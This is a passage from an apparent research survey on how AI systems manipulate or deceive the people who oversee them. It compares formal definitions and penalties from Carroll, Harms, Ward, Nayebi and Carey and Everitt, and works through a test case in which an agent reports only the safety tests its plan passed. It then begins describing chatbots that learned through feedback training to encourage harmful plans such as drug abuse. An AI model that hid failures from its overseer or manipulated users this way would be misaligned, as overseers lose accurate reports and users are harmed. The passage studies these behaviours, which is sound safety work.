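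The most similar method for language models protects the model from the user rather than the user from the model. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) addresses models that give in to a confident user even though their internal belief hasn't changed. Without further training, the method ties the model's answer to the one it would have given without the pressure, much as a path-specific objective ties beliefs to a default.

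Their method is also meant to let evidence through. In their benchmark, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence if the prompt describes the source as reliable, and as pressure if it doesn't. A path-specific objective blocks the reward for changing an overseer's mind whether the agent used evidence or pressure. To apply their method to a human overseer, designers would need a comparable label for everything the agent tells the overseer.

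## Penalising any change in the overseer's views

A path-specific objective removes only the agent's motive to influence people, so the bicycle shop's customers can still end up overrating the bicycle. Designers can instead limit the effect. They compare the person's views with those the person would have held without the agent, and penalise or forbid any difference, whatever caused it.

### Reward functions that change

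Carroll and colleagues call their 2024 model, from which Bob, Derek and Charlie come, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds two things to the standard process. The person's cognitive state θ changes along with the state of the world s, so the transition function gives the probability of both:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

Each θ also has its own reward function R_θ. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.

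To define influence, the model needs an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. Write ξ^θ for the whole sequence of cognitive states the person passes through. The natural course is the probability distribution over these sequences when the AI does nothing, and a policy π influences the person if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

The penalty applies to any difference in the overseer's views, however small and in whichever direction. It applies whatever the agent's motive, and whether or not what it told the overseer was true.

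Because the definition compares probabilities, it can still miss changes to individuals. Suppose someone left alone is equally likely to end up for or against a proposal. An agent that could foresee the outcome and always bring about the opposite one would leave both probabilities at one half, so by this definition it would have no influence. (The same gap separates unriggable learning processes from uninfluenceable ones.)

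### Bob's two reward functions

In the conspiracy-theory example, the AI chooses at every step between showing Bob conspiracy theories and doing nothing. If it shows them, he is a believer at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. His ratings are:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

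Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him the theories, even if he somehow became a believer, while believing Bob wants it always to show them. No policy is best under both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

If the AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time, converting him scores higher from the third step, when the total is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. If the AI uses only Bob's final views, converting him scores higher after just one step, because the converted Bob rates his own conversion at 100.

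Adding up the ratings assumes that natural Bob and believing Bob use a common scale, which is disputed. A defender of adding them up could say that the numbers must be wrong, because if Bob really objected to becoming a believer, he would rate the first exposure low enough to outweigh all the later satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues answer that believing Bob could then raise his own ratings to outweigh that low one, and natural Bob could lower his again, without end.

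Including θ in the state of the world lets designers write a single reward function that depends on Bob's cognitive state, but they still have to decide which Bob's rating applies at each step.

The same table describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100, and energised Diana rates it at 100. Many people who would object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no rule that depends only on the numbers can allow one and forbid the other.

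### Forbidding any departure from the natural course

The strictest objective in the paper maximises the ratings the person gives at the time,

E[Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

but only over policies for which P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop). The agent can safely aim to please the person at every step because it may not change who that person is. It never shows Bob the theories and never pushes Derek, the reluctant poet, into poetry. It also leaves Diana on the couch.

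This objective selects the inaction policy in all five of the paper's worked examples. In the clickbait example, that means showing honest news, but only because Carroll and colleagues counted honest news as inaction. They reasoned that a feed ranked by upvotes would show it by default, and they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The constraint so often favours inaction because θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Almost anything a person reads and takes in will alter some part of θ, and the constraint forbids even small or unlikely changes. An agent could tidy files that nobody looks at, but it could not tell its overseer about a fault in its own work, because that would change how the overseer rates the work. Yet the 2015 requirements for a corrigible agent include reporting broken safety measures.

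Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others, three of which appeared in earlier sections as initial reward, final reward and myopic training.

| Objective | Views used to score each step | Influence it can still reward | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's views at that step | Any change that raises later ratings enough | Low |
| Final reward | The person's views at the end | Any change that makes the person approve in hindsight | Lowest |
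| Initial reward | The person's views at the start | Locking in those views, or changing the person to satisfy them | Low |
| Natural-shifts reward | The views the person would have had under inaction | Changes that those views favour | Moderate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's views at that step, kept to the natural course | None | Very high |
| Myopic reward | The person's present views, for one step only | Changes that pay off at once | Moderate |
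| Privileged reward | One set of views chosen by the designers | Changes that those views favour | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set of views the person could reach | Only changes that none of them rates worse than inaction | Very high |

The natural-shifts objective also uses the inaction policy, but only to decide whose judgement counts, much as a counterfactual reward function does. It leads the AI to push Derek into poetry, because Derek would want to be a poet if nobody had influenced him, and to show clickbait, because a reader who has never seen clickbait still trusts the headlines. The constraint prevents both, but it also prevents nearly everything else. Carroll and colleagues found no objective among the eight that reliably avoids harmful influence and still lets the AI be useful.

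### Harms's measure

A penalty is more flexible than a constraint, since the agent can accept some influence if it gains enough in other ways. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measure of this kind in his 2024 post *Formal Faux Corrigibility*. The measure gives the agent credit for increasing a person's power and reduces the credit if the person's values change.

Power here means how much a person's actions matter for getting what they value. In Harms's example, a queen called Alice rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite nine times in ten and each other dish one time in twenty. If her servants always bring what she orders, her meals are worth 70 on average. If her orders came from randomly chosen tastes, each dish would be equally likely and the average would be about 13. The difference, about 57, is her power over her diet. If the servants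 ignored her orders and worked out her favourite from her body language, she would eat better, but her power would be zero because her orders would change nothing.

An agent's empowerment of a person is the power it is expected to give them, minus the power they would have if it followed π₀, a policy of doing nothing. The full measure is

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

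V stands for the person's values, and sim is a similarity score that runs from 0, when the two distributions don't overlap, to 1, when they are identical. Multiplying the two terms means Harms doesn't have to decide how much power would make up for a given change in values.

Harms also gives a formula for manipulation itself:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

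This is zero if the agent leaves the person's values alone and doesn't reduce their power.

Suppose a philosophy lesson would increase a student's power by 10 but lower the similarity to 0.8. Its corrigibility score is 10 × 0.8 = 8. A lesson that adds only 9 but changes nobody's values scores 9, so the agent prefers it. The philosophy lesson also gets a manipulation score of 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, even if everything in it is true and the student is glad to have heard it. Harms admits this fault, using the history of philosophy as the example, and offers the similarity term only as a stopgap for lack of a better formalism.

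Comparing the person with how they would be if the AI were inactive creates another problem. If a propagandist would have changed the person's values, an AI that protects the person lowers its own similarity score. In the extreme, the AI has reason to make the propagandist's changes itself. The owners of an inactive AI would also probably replace it, and if the replacement would have changed their values, the working AI raises its score by making the same changes.

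Harms suggested a narrower comparison, with what the person would value if the AI froze only for the present moment. An AI scored this way could protect the person on request. But each comparison would start from a person the AI had already influenced, so many small changes could add up without ever incurring a large penalty.

Harms later found a worse fault in the power term and recommended discarding the whole formula except as a cautionary tale. Power is a difference, so an agent can increase it by making the subtracted case worse. In the general formula, the subtracted case is one where a person's actions match their values, as they normally do in reality. An agent maximising the measure could therefore ruin the world by most people's standards whenever someone asked for what they actually wanted. Fixing this would not raise the philosophy lesson's low score, which comes from the similarity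 term.

### The closed shop and the pigs

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes objected that Harms had understated how bad the stopgap was, since even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that the penalty should apply only to terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI could still say that a shop was closed, which would change Harms's plan to go there. It shouldn't tell intense stories about the suffering of pigs and thereby change how much Harms cares about pigs. (Harms allowed one exception, for stories needed to counteract some other pressure and keep Harms's values close to what they would have been with an inactive AI.)

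Byrnes then added a note to the post saying that the criticism might be overstated. But the stopgap still didn't help with Byrnes's own problem of how to give goals to an AI modelled loosely on the human brain. Byrnes has ideas for installing simple, concrete goals in such a system, but the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is neither simple nor concrete.

I think the reply works for most of what an overseer needs to hear. An overseer who withdraws approval after learning that a safety test failed has changed a plan but kept the same values. The reply doesn't work for the stories about pigs, which may be true. Someone who cares more about pigs after hearing them may have good reason to, yet Harms's penalty treats that change the same way as brainwashing with an equal effect on the person's values.

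One reader suggested giving each instruction an allowance of influence, so that a request to learn philosophy would permit as much influence as a philosophy lesson usually has. Harms found this promising but pointed out that an agent might use the allowance badly, for example by letting a propagandist influence the student in return for resources.

### A penalty tested on simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a penalty on a simulated recommender in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and engagement is higher when an item points the same way. All users start near 130 degrees, then drift towards preferences they expect the available content to satisfy more easily. The researchers made users choose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement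 by moving users there.

A real recommender can record what it showed and what people chose, but not their preferences. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 records of simulated users interacting with earlier recommenders for ten steps each. The network estimates a user's next preferences from their history, and a fixed formula turns the estimate into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong.

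The researchers forecast what a new recommender would do to people by running it on users simulated by this network. They first checked the network's estimates of users' next preferences, which were almost as good as those of a method given the true rules of the simulation. This held even when the formula for choices was somewhat wrong. The network also forecast fairly well how preferences would drift under random recommendations, although it had no data from a purely random recommender.

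The penalised recommender maximises the sum of three scores for each item a user picks:

r(u_t) + r(u_0) + r(u_t^random).

The first score is the item's value under the user's current preferences, and the second is its value under their initial ones. The third uses the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. Maximising the sum is equivalent to maximising the first score, current engagement, minus a third of its gap from each of the other two. A recommender that changes people's tastes and then caters to the new ones does well on the first score but badly on the others.

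The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated runs, all scored with the users' true preferences. Unlike the myopic recommender, the "long-term" ones plan ahead.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
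| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Long-term, penalised, trained only on the network's users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users into one region of the circle, far from where they began. It got the most engagement, but the items users engaged with would have had slightly negative value to them at the start. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both reference points. Engagement fell by about 30%, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

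The penalised recommender has a higher total partly because the researchers trained it on the same three scores. The last row is better evidence, because the penalty still worked on the "real" simulated users even though that recommender never interacted with them during training.

The network's forecasts were less reliable for the recommender that most needed watching, the unpenalised long-term one trained on the network's users. The network forecast a total of 7.17 across the three scores, but the true total was 3.36. For the penalised one, it forecast 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. The forecasts ranked the two correctly but made the manipulative one look much less harmful than it was.

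This penalty is milder than the constraint because it depends on the items people pick, and not directly on how much their preferences have changed. A user's tastes could change completely without penalty if the items suited both the old tastes and the new. It still penalises a recommender for introducing someone to music they come to love, if they would have disliked it before and would not have found it through random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will penalise harmless recommenders.

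They also designed the simulation so that planning ahead would lead to manipulation, and each recommender could choose among only six mixes of content. An assistant that writes its own arguments has far more ways to influence people, and the network's training data might not cover some of them. The agent that learned to tamper in many small steps found this kind of gap in its detector.

### What has to be measured

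To compute any of these penalties, designers need to know the person's current views. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method infers from that person's feedback at the time. Such methods also pick up moods, biases and appetite. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants an assistant to serve it, but whether their preferences have changed is debatable. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief about the world generally shouldn't count as a change of reward function, but they note that current methods don't separate the two. Harms's exemption for the closed shop depends on being able to separate them.

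Designers also need a scale for measuring how much views differ, so that a new opinion about pigs can count for more than a new favourite font. They also need to decide how much weight the penalty gets against the agent's other goals. The three scores in the 2022 experiment had equal weight. Harms's product doesn't require a choice of weight, but it still needs a scale.

Then they need to predict how views change with the agent and without it. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning this from a large and varied group of people, assuming that people in the same cognitive state judge things alike and change in the same ways. In the 2022 experiment, the predictions came from choices alone, but this required assuming a known formula for how preferences produce choices.

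The comparison with inaction is easier to estimate than a path-specific score in one respect, because it requires only the distribution of views under each policy, not two outcomes for the same person on the same occasion. A company could withhold its assistant from a random group of users and compare their views with everyone else's. That would measure the average effect, though changes in opposite directions could cancel out. A single overseer who has worked with the same agent for a year has no comparison group, so designers would have to rely on a model of what that person would otherwise think.

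## Separating manipulation from legitimate persuasion

A penalty for changing the overseer's views applies to true warnings as well as lies. Testing all the definitions so far on one case shows how each treats the difference between the two.

### Four messages to a mistaken overseer

An agent proposes a plan and runs ten safety tests on it. The plan passes eight and fails two, and the failures mean it is unsafe. The overseer has seen no results and wrongly believes the plan is safe. Before the overseer decides, the agent can report all ten results, report only the eight passes, flatter the overseer, or send nothing.

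Suppose the overseer approves the plan with probability 0.1 after the full report, 0.9 after the selective one, 0.8 after flattery and 0.7 after silence. The agent gets 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and has no other stake in the plan. For the overseer, approving a safe plan is worth 1, approving an unsafe one is worth −5, and rejecting either is worth 0.

Ordinary training on approval teaches the agent to report only the tests that passed. Several definitions remove that preference by making the agent indifferent to which message it sends. A TI-ignoring current-RF agent scores the plan with its current reward function, which no message can change. A counterfactual agent with silence as its baseline gets a score of 0.7 whatever it sends, as does a path-specific agent that treats the overseer's beliefs as delicate and silence as the default. An LCDT agent assumes that no message can affect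 the overseer's decision. These agents have no motive to mislead the overseer, but they also have no motive to mention the failed tests.

A different baseline helps only partly. If the counterfactual baseline is to report everything, the agent credits this plan with 0.1 whatever it reports, so it has an incentive to propose a better plan but still gains nothing by sending the report.

A direct learner, which treats approval as evidence of what the overseer wants, can have a reason to send the full report. If its model of the overseer is accurate, it will treat a verdict reached without the test results as weak evidence of which risks the overseer accepts, and a verdict on the full report as stronger evidence.

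Under decoupled approval, flattery that raises every rating equally cancels out. But a complete report on a plan and a selective one that omits the plan's failures both change the rating of that plan in particular, and the agent learns from the changed rating in both cases. If the message and the decision are separate steps, MONA rewards each message according to how much the overseer approves of it. An overseer who values thorough reporting may score the complete report highest, but can't mark down the selective one for omitting failures they don't know about.

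The penalty on changed views gives the strangest result, because it falls most heavily on the full report, the only message that corrects the overseer's mistake. Compared with silence, flattery changes the chance of approval by 10 percentage points, the selective report by 20 and the full report by 60.

| Definition | Full report | Selective report | Flattery | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on approval | Lowest reward | Highest reward | High reward | Moderate reward |
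| Current-RF optimisation, TI-ignoring | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Counterfactual feedback | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Direct learning with an accurate model | Rewarded if it makes the verdict more informative | Little or no gain | No gain | No gain |
| Decoupled approval | Not rewarded, but lowers the plan's rating | Not rewarded, but raises the plan's rating | Ignored if it raises all ratings equally | Ignored |
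| MONA | Depends on the overseer's opinion of it | Depends on the overseer's opinion of it | Depends on the overseer's opinion of it | Depends on the overseer's opinion of it |
| LCDT | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Path-specific objective | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Penalty on any change in views | Heaviest penalty | Moderate penalty | Light penalty | No penalty |

No definition in the table reliably rewards the full report and penalises the selective one. To do that, a definition has to specify what is wrong with a selective report in which every sentence is true.

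### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds that they draw on four properties: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each describes some aspect of the selective report but is hard to measure.

The agent has an incentive to send the selective report because doing so earns it 0.9 instead of 0.7. But a system can also manipulate people without an incentive, for example by imitating human writing that contains manipulation.

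In this account, a system has intent if it reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves some objective. One possible test is to change the consequences of the behaviour and check whether the system adapts. If we replaced the overseer with one who distrusts reports that contain only passes, an agent that was trying to win approval would change its message. The test can show that an agent is trying to change someone's mind, but so is an honest persuader, such as a good teacher who replaces an explanation that isn't working.

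Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It separates the two reports best, because the overseer can see what the full report is doing but doesn't know that the selective one leaves anything out. It works less well for flattery, which people often recognise and enjoy anyway. It is also hard to measure, because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them makes them more likely to say yes. Many AI systems may already count as covert simply because nobody understands them well.

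Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. In the test case, silence leaves the overseer with an expected value of 0.7 × (−5) = −3.5. The selective report lowers this to −4.5 and flattery to −4, while the full report raises it to −0.5. These are the results we want, but we could calculate them only because we already knew the plan was unsafe.

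Some apparent manipulation does good. Registering people as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases the number of donors, largely because changing a default takes effort. People disagree about whether this nudge is harmless or is itself a harm because it bypasses deliberation. The review doesn't settle on a single definition of manipulation and recommends audits and more democratic control of AI systems alongside further technical work.

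### Intentionally causing a false belief

Deception is narrower than manipulation. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. It defines belief by behaviour, so an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true. The definition can therefore be applied to systems whose internal workings nobody can read.

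The definition covers the selective report even though every sentence in it is true. Using the earlier test for intention, we ask whether another message would have served the agent just as well if the overseer were certain to keep believing the plan was safe. It would have, so the agent sent the report to sustain that belief. The definition does not cover the full report, because it causes no false belief. Flattery deceives the overseer about the plan only if it changes what they believe about the plan, not if it just puts them in a generous mood.

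Silence is harder to classify because the overseer already held the false belief. Compared with giving the full report, staying silent causes that belief to continue, and an agent that stayed silent to achieve this would count as deceptive. But silence causes no change if we compare the overseer's beliefs before and after.

Ward and colleagues also give graphical conditions for deception, based on the path test for intention. They used path-specific objectives to reduce deception in experiments with reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The language models' goal was to have their answers judged truthful, which they could achieve by answering truthfully or by giving false answers that the judge accepts.

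This is the closest any of the definitions has come to producing a trained language model that doesn't mislead the person judging it. But in the test case, the same objective makes the agent indifferent between the full report and silence, so training against deception can prevent deception and still leave the overseer uninformed. The definition also doesn't cover an agent that misleads people by accident, or one that uses true and vivid stories to change what they care about.

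*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that AI researchers often use too thin a notion of honesty, such as saying what one believes. A richer notion would depend on the speaker's social role. For example, we expect a safety inspector, but not an advertiser, to mention failed tests without being asked. But the social role of AI systems is still unclear, so the norms of honesty that apply to them are unclear too.

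### Ranking truthfulness above the task

Nayebi's scheme for corrigible agents gives truthfulness a fixed place among five goals. In order of priority, they are deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum,

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with weights far enough apart that no gain on the lower goals can make up for a failure on truthfulness. Since the truthfulness score U₃ is either +1 or −1, a lie costs 2α₃. The most it could gain is α₄ from lower impact and 2Bα₅ from the task, where the task score lies between −B and B. With B = 1 and weights of 6, 5 and 1 for the last three goals, a lie costs 12 and gains at most 7.

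In the test case, the full report, the selective report and silence tie on truthfulness. Nayebi relies on the fourth goal to stop true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. That goal compares certain measures of the world, such as whether the off switch works, with what they would be if the agent did nothing at that step. If one of the measures were whether the plan had done permanent damage, the selective report would be penalized for making damage more likely. But the penalty counts changes in either direction, so the full report can be penalized more for preventing the damage.

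Strict ranking does protect against a common weakness of single reward scores, which is that enough task reward can outweigh a safety rule. Nayebi also proved that small errors in planning or in learning the five scores raise the chance of a violation at most in proportion to their size. A violation means acting without approval, lying, or having an avoidable impact.

Nayebi proved a limit on verification too. For any computer program, it is possible to build an agent that idles while the program runs, then does something forbidden if the program stops. A checker that could determine, for every agent, whether it would ever misbehave could therefore also determine whether any given program would ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. If the check covers only a fixed number of steps, a randomised procedure can complete it in a reasonable time.

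Such a check finds only the violations that the scheme defines, so a selective report would pass unless the designers had already classed it as weakening human control. The 2025 version of the paper called the framework implementable and suggested estimating truthfulness by checking a language model's statements against retrieved sources. The version published in February 2026 says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models, and neither version reports training a model.

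### What a vigilant overseer has to do

Carey and Everitt's three-part condition for good conduct, mentioned in the first section, approaches the problem from the overseer's side. They call it shutdown instructability. Write H for the human's request, S for whether the agent keeps running, and U for the value to the human. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the agent has shut down. Formally, the parts are:

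- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent would always shut down if the human asked.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever E[U | information] < E[U_{S=0} | information], where the information is what the human can observe.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting down never leaves the human worse off on average.

The agent must ensure with probability 1 that the human is vigilant. The third part stops it from making itself indispensable, since a vigilant human wouldn't shut down an agent whose absence would be a disaster. The human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary.

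Whether vigilance requires the full report depends on how common unsafe plans are. Rejecting a plan counts as a shutdown here. If one plan in ten is unsafe and the agent never reports any results, an average plan is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Given what the overseer can see, letting every plan through is better than stopping, so the overseer counts as vigilant even when the plan is unsafe. The same is true if the agent sends a list of eight passes with every plan, safe or not. With full reports, the overseer would reject the unsafe plans, and the average would rise to 0.9.

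If three plans in ten are unsafe, the average without reports is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. A vigilant overseer would then have to reject every plan that came without evidence, and the agent would need to send full reports to get anything approved.

Carey and Everitt write that an agent meeting the conditions can't use deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The example suggests a narrower guarantee, that the agent can't do so in a way that makes continuing worse on average than stopping, given what the human knows. The conditions require the overseer to make the right decision with the available information, but they don't require the agent to supply enough of it.

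Carey and Everitt show why control matters separately from good results. One of their imaginary chatbots manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down whenever it should, because it has worked out what the user really values. But if the user came to value simply being obeyed, this chatbot would score −1, while switching it off would score 0. They proved that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it would do at least as well as being shut down after any change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

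The condition is hard to compute because vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and designers who had that could simply build an agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer, or agents trained to explain the consequences of their plans. Both would push the agent towards the full report.

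### Giving every version of the person a veto

Instead of judging the message, we could ask everyone the overseer might become. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every cognitive state θ the person could reach.

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by the person in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the ParetoUD objective from the previous section picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another.

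Unlike a penalty on changed views, this rule allows influence that every version of the person welcomes. A tutor may change a pupil a great deal, as long as the pupil prefers the lessons to no lessons both before and after the course. The rule forbids showing Bob the conspiracy theories that would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because his natural self vetoes them.

The rule gives the wrong answer in the test case. An overseer who thinks the plan is safe values its approval at 1, so this version scores silence at 0.7 and the full report at 0.1, and vetoes the full report. An informed overseer values approval at −5, which leads to vetoes of both the selective report and flattery, so only silence passes.

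The problem is that θ includes beliefs, so the preferences of a version of the person who is simply mistaken also count. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of judging everything as the person would with correct beliefs. Then only the preferences of the informed overseer would count, and that overseer prefers the full report to silence and silence to the other two messages. But someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct, and an agent that could be trusted to do that wouldn't need much oversight.

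A mistaken overseer would probably also want to hear about failed tests. The model can't represent this preference directly, because its reward functions rate events, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding preferences about one's own preferences might better capture legitimacy and autonomy.

The rule gets stricter as the AI becomes more persuasive, because every state the AI could bring about counts as reachable, including various kinds of fanaticism. As the AI gets better at creating fanatics, more of them get a veto over what it does for everyone else.

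### What the person would conclude on reflection

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers comparing a person with an idealised copy of them who has unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. Under this test, an AI counsels the person if it pushes them towards the copy's conclusions and manipulates them if it pushes them away.

The idealised overseer can't learn by reflection alone that two tests failed. Without access to the results, they may go on believing that the plan is safe, and the definition will then count the full report as manipulation. They therefore need the relevant facts as well as time to reflect. If they have both, the definition correctly classifies the full report as counsel, the selective report and flattery as manipulation, and silence as neither.

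A definition of manipulation based only on the conclusion the overseer reaches can count a lie as legitimate counsel. If the agent invents eight failed tests to frighten the overseer into rejecting a bad plan, the definition allows the lie because it pushes the overseer towards the right conclusion. The definition therefore needs a further rule about how the overseer is led to that conclusion.

Byrnes also worries that a person given unlimited time might go mad, and says it isn't clear how many people's reflections would end in true beliefs. Another of his doubts is that an AI that served an idealised copy's conclusions might ignore the actual person's current instructions. Carroll and colleagues add that nobody can put people in the required state to collect their feedback. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed judging ethical questions by what an ideal observer would think, said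 that such an observer would have to be omniscient.

Some comments on Byrnes's post offer versions that would be easier to approximate. One suggests training a fast AI system to predict the results of a slower method that people already trust for revising beliefs. The system would avoid manipulating people for the same reason many people avoid heroin, which is that they don't regard the resulting change in their desires as legitimate.

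Another comment describes a proposal associated with the Alignment Research Center. The AI considers the overseer's future selves that would result from each possible action, and acts only if they approve on the whole. Each future self can question an AI that answers honestly. An overseer who had received the selective report could ask whether any tests had failed, and would probably then object to having been given it.

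This replaces the veto with something more like a vote, so the result depends on how much weight each self gets. Suppose one experience would shift a person's preference toward cats over dogs by one unit, and no experience would shift it the other way. If selves who have had the experience and selves who haven't count equally, the person's preference should shift by half a unit. The proposal doesn't show that equal weights are right.

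### The case against a formal line

Bob's conversion and Diana's nudging have identical numbers. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that a model's formal structure may not be enough to determine the right verdict.

The same thing can happen with evidence. A full report on an unsafe plan lowers the chance of approval from 0.7 to 0.1. Invented failures could have the same effect on approval of a safe plan. The two cases have the same causal diagram, the same probabilities and the same rewards for the agent.

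We can separate them by adding a variable for whether the report is true. The argument therefore shows that the models used so far leave out information the verdict depends on, not that no formal model could draw the line. For reports of test results, the missing information is a fact that someone can check. For Bob and Diana, designers would have to supply a judgement about which changes in a person are good. Carroll and colleagues accept that such judgements are unavoidable, but point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

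Byrnes makes a deeper objection, that the everyday concept of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of the mind. People tend to treat a person's desires as having no earlier cause, which is part of the ordinary idea of free will. When they ask who is responsible for an action, they trace it back to somebody's free will and stop there. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the press back to Bob and say Bob manipulated Ahmed.

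Everyone's desires have causes, including hunger, upbringing and earlier conversations. The better an observer can predict how those causes work, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was really the person's own. Byrnes worries that a very capable AI will understand people so well that it will stop considering this question when it makes plans.

People also choose their words according to whether they approve, calling influence "counsel" or "inspiration" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. Byrnes notes that people who become good at predicting others generally use the skill and describe what they do in flattering terms. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation might do the same while gradually shifting its users' norms.

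One commenter objected that we can describe deception without mentioning free will. In the commenter's description, A tells B falsehoods or half-truths, B predictably forms incorrect beliefs, and B then acts in ways that serve A's preferences. Byrnes accepted that particular examples may not need the idea of free will, but said the discussion of it was meant to show only that a formal definition might not exist.

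The objection works well for the test case, where the overseer is wrong about a fact and the agent knows it, but it doesn't help much when true information changes what people value. The case against a formal line is therefore much stronger for changes in values than in factual beliefs, though Byrnes would add that the two are hard to separate in practice.

### Wentworth's reply

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that a workable notion of non-manipulation probably exists, because any general problem-solver needs one internally. Such a system breaks problems into smaller ones and gives them to different parts of itself. One part could often achieve its own goal more easily by overwriting another part's goal. A system whose parts kept doing this couldn't complete complicated tasks, so a working system must have some way to prevent it. Wentworth suspects that different intelligent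 systems would arrive at similar solutions, but admits that the argument doesn't show what the solution is.

Byrnes tested the idea with the example of someone who wants to wear a wet sweater in ten minutes. The larger goal is to look nice, and the smaller one is to dry the sweater. Very high heat would dry it in time but shrink it. Byrnes attributed to Wentworth the view that we need to explain why the part of the mind drying the sweater doesn't delete the goal of looking nice.

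Byrnes answers that the mind doesn't contain separate parts in this sense. Someone looking at one corner of a painting still interprets it in the context of the whole, and someone drying a sweater still has the evening in mind. For AI, this suggests only the obvious plan of having the AI keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop ideas that would bother the supervisor.

Wentworth replied that the drying part would take attention away from the other goal without deleting it. People do often get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but said that people later notice the failure and learn from it.

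Even if Wentworth is right about the parts of a single mind, the result may not apply to an AI and its overseer. The parts of a mind can serve one overall goal, so a part that damages the others also damages that goal. An agent rewarded for approval, however, loses no reward when its overseer approves an unsafe plan.

Another comment in the same discussion comes closer to a usable criterion. A reasoner that discovered it was vulnerable to certain strange inputs would protect itself against them, but not against evidence or good arguments, because it benefits from being open to those. On this view, legitimate persuasion is influence that people would still want to be open to once they understood how it worked. An overseer who learned how all four messages worked would want protection from flattery and selective reports, but would keep reading full reports.

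The criterion depends on when people are asked, because people whom an AI has already brainwashed may be glad of it. Byrnes therefore says that people should judge an influence before it happens. Advance consent isn't reliable either, since some people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel manipulated.

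## Language models trained on human feedback

Language models can learn to mislead people when their training rewards people's approval. Two studies showed this in 2024, one with simulated users and one with human judges. Both used small models that are long out of date, so the studies are better evidence of what this training rewards than of what current models can do.

### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

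In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already behaved safely in nearly all of their tests. In each round of training, the model talked to users played by another language model, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made it more likely to write replies like the well-rated ones. Conversations lasted one or two turns and started from about 128,000 different openings across four tasks.

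| Task | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
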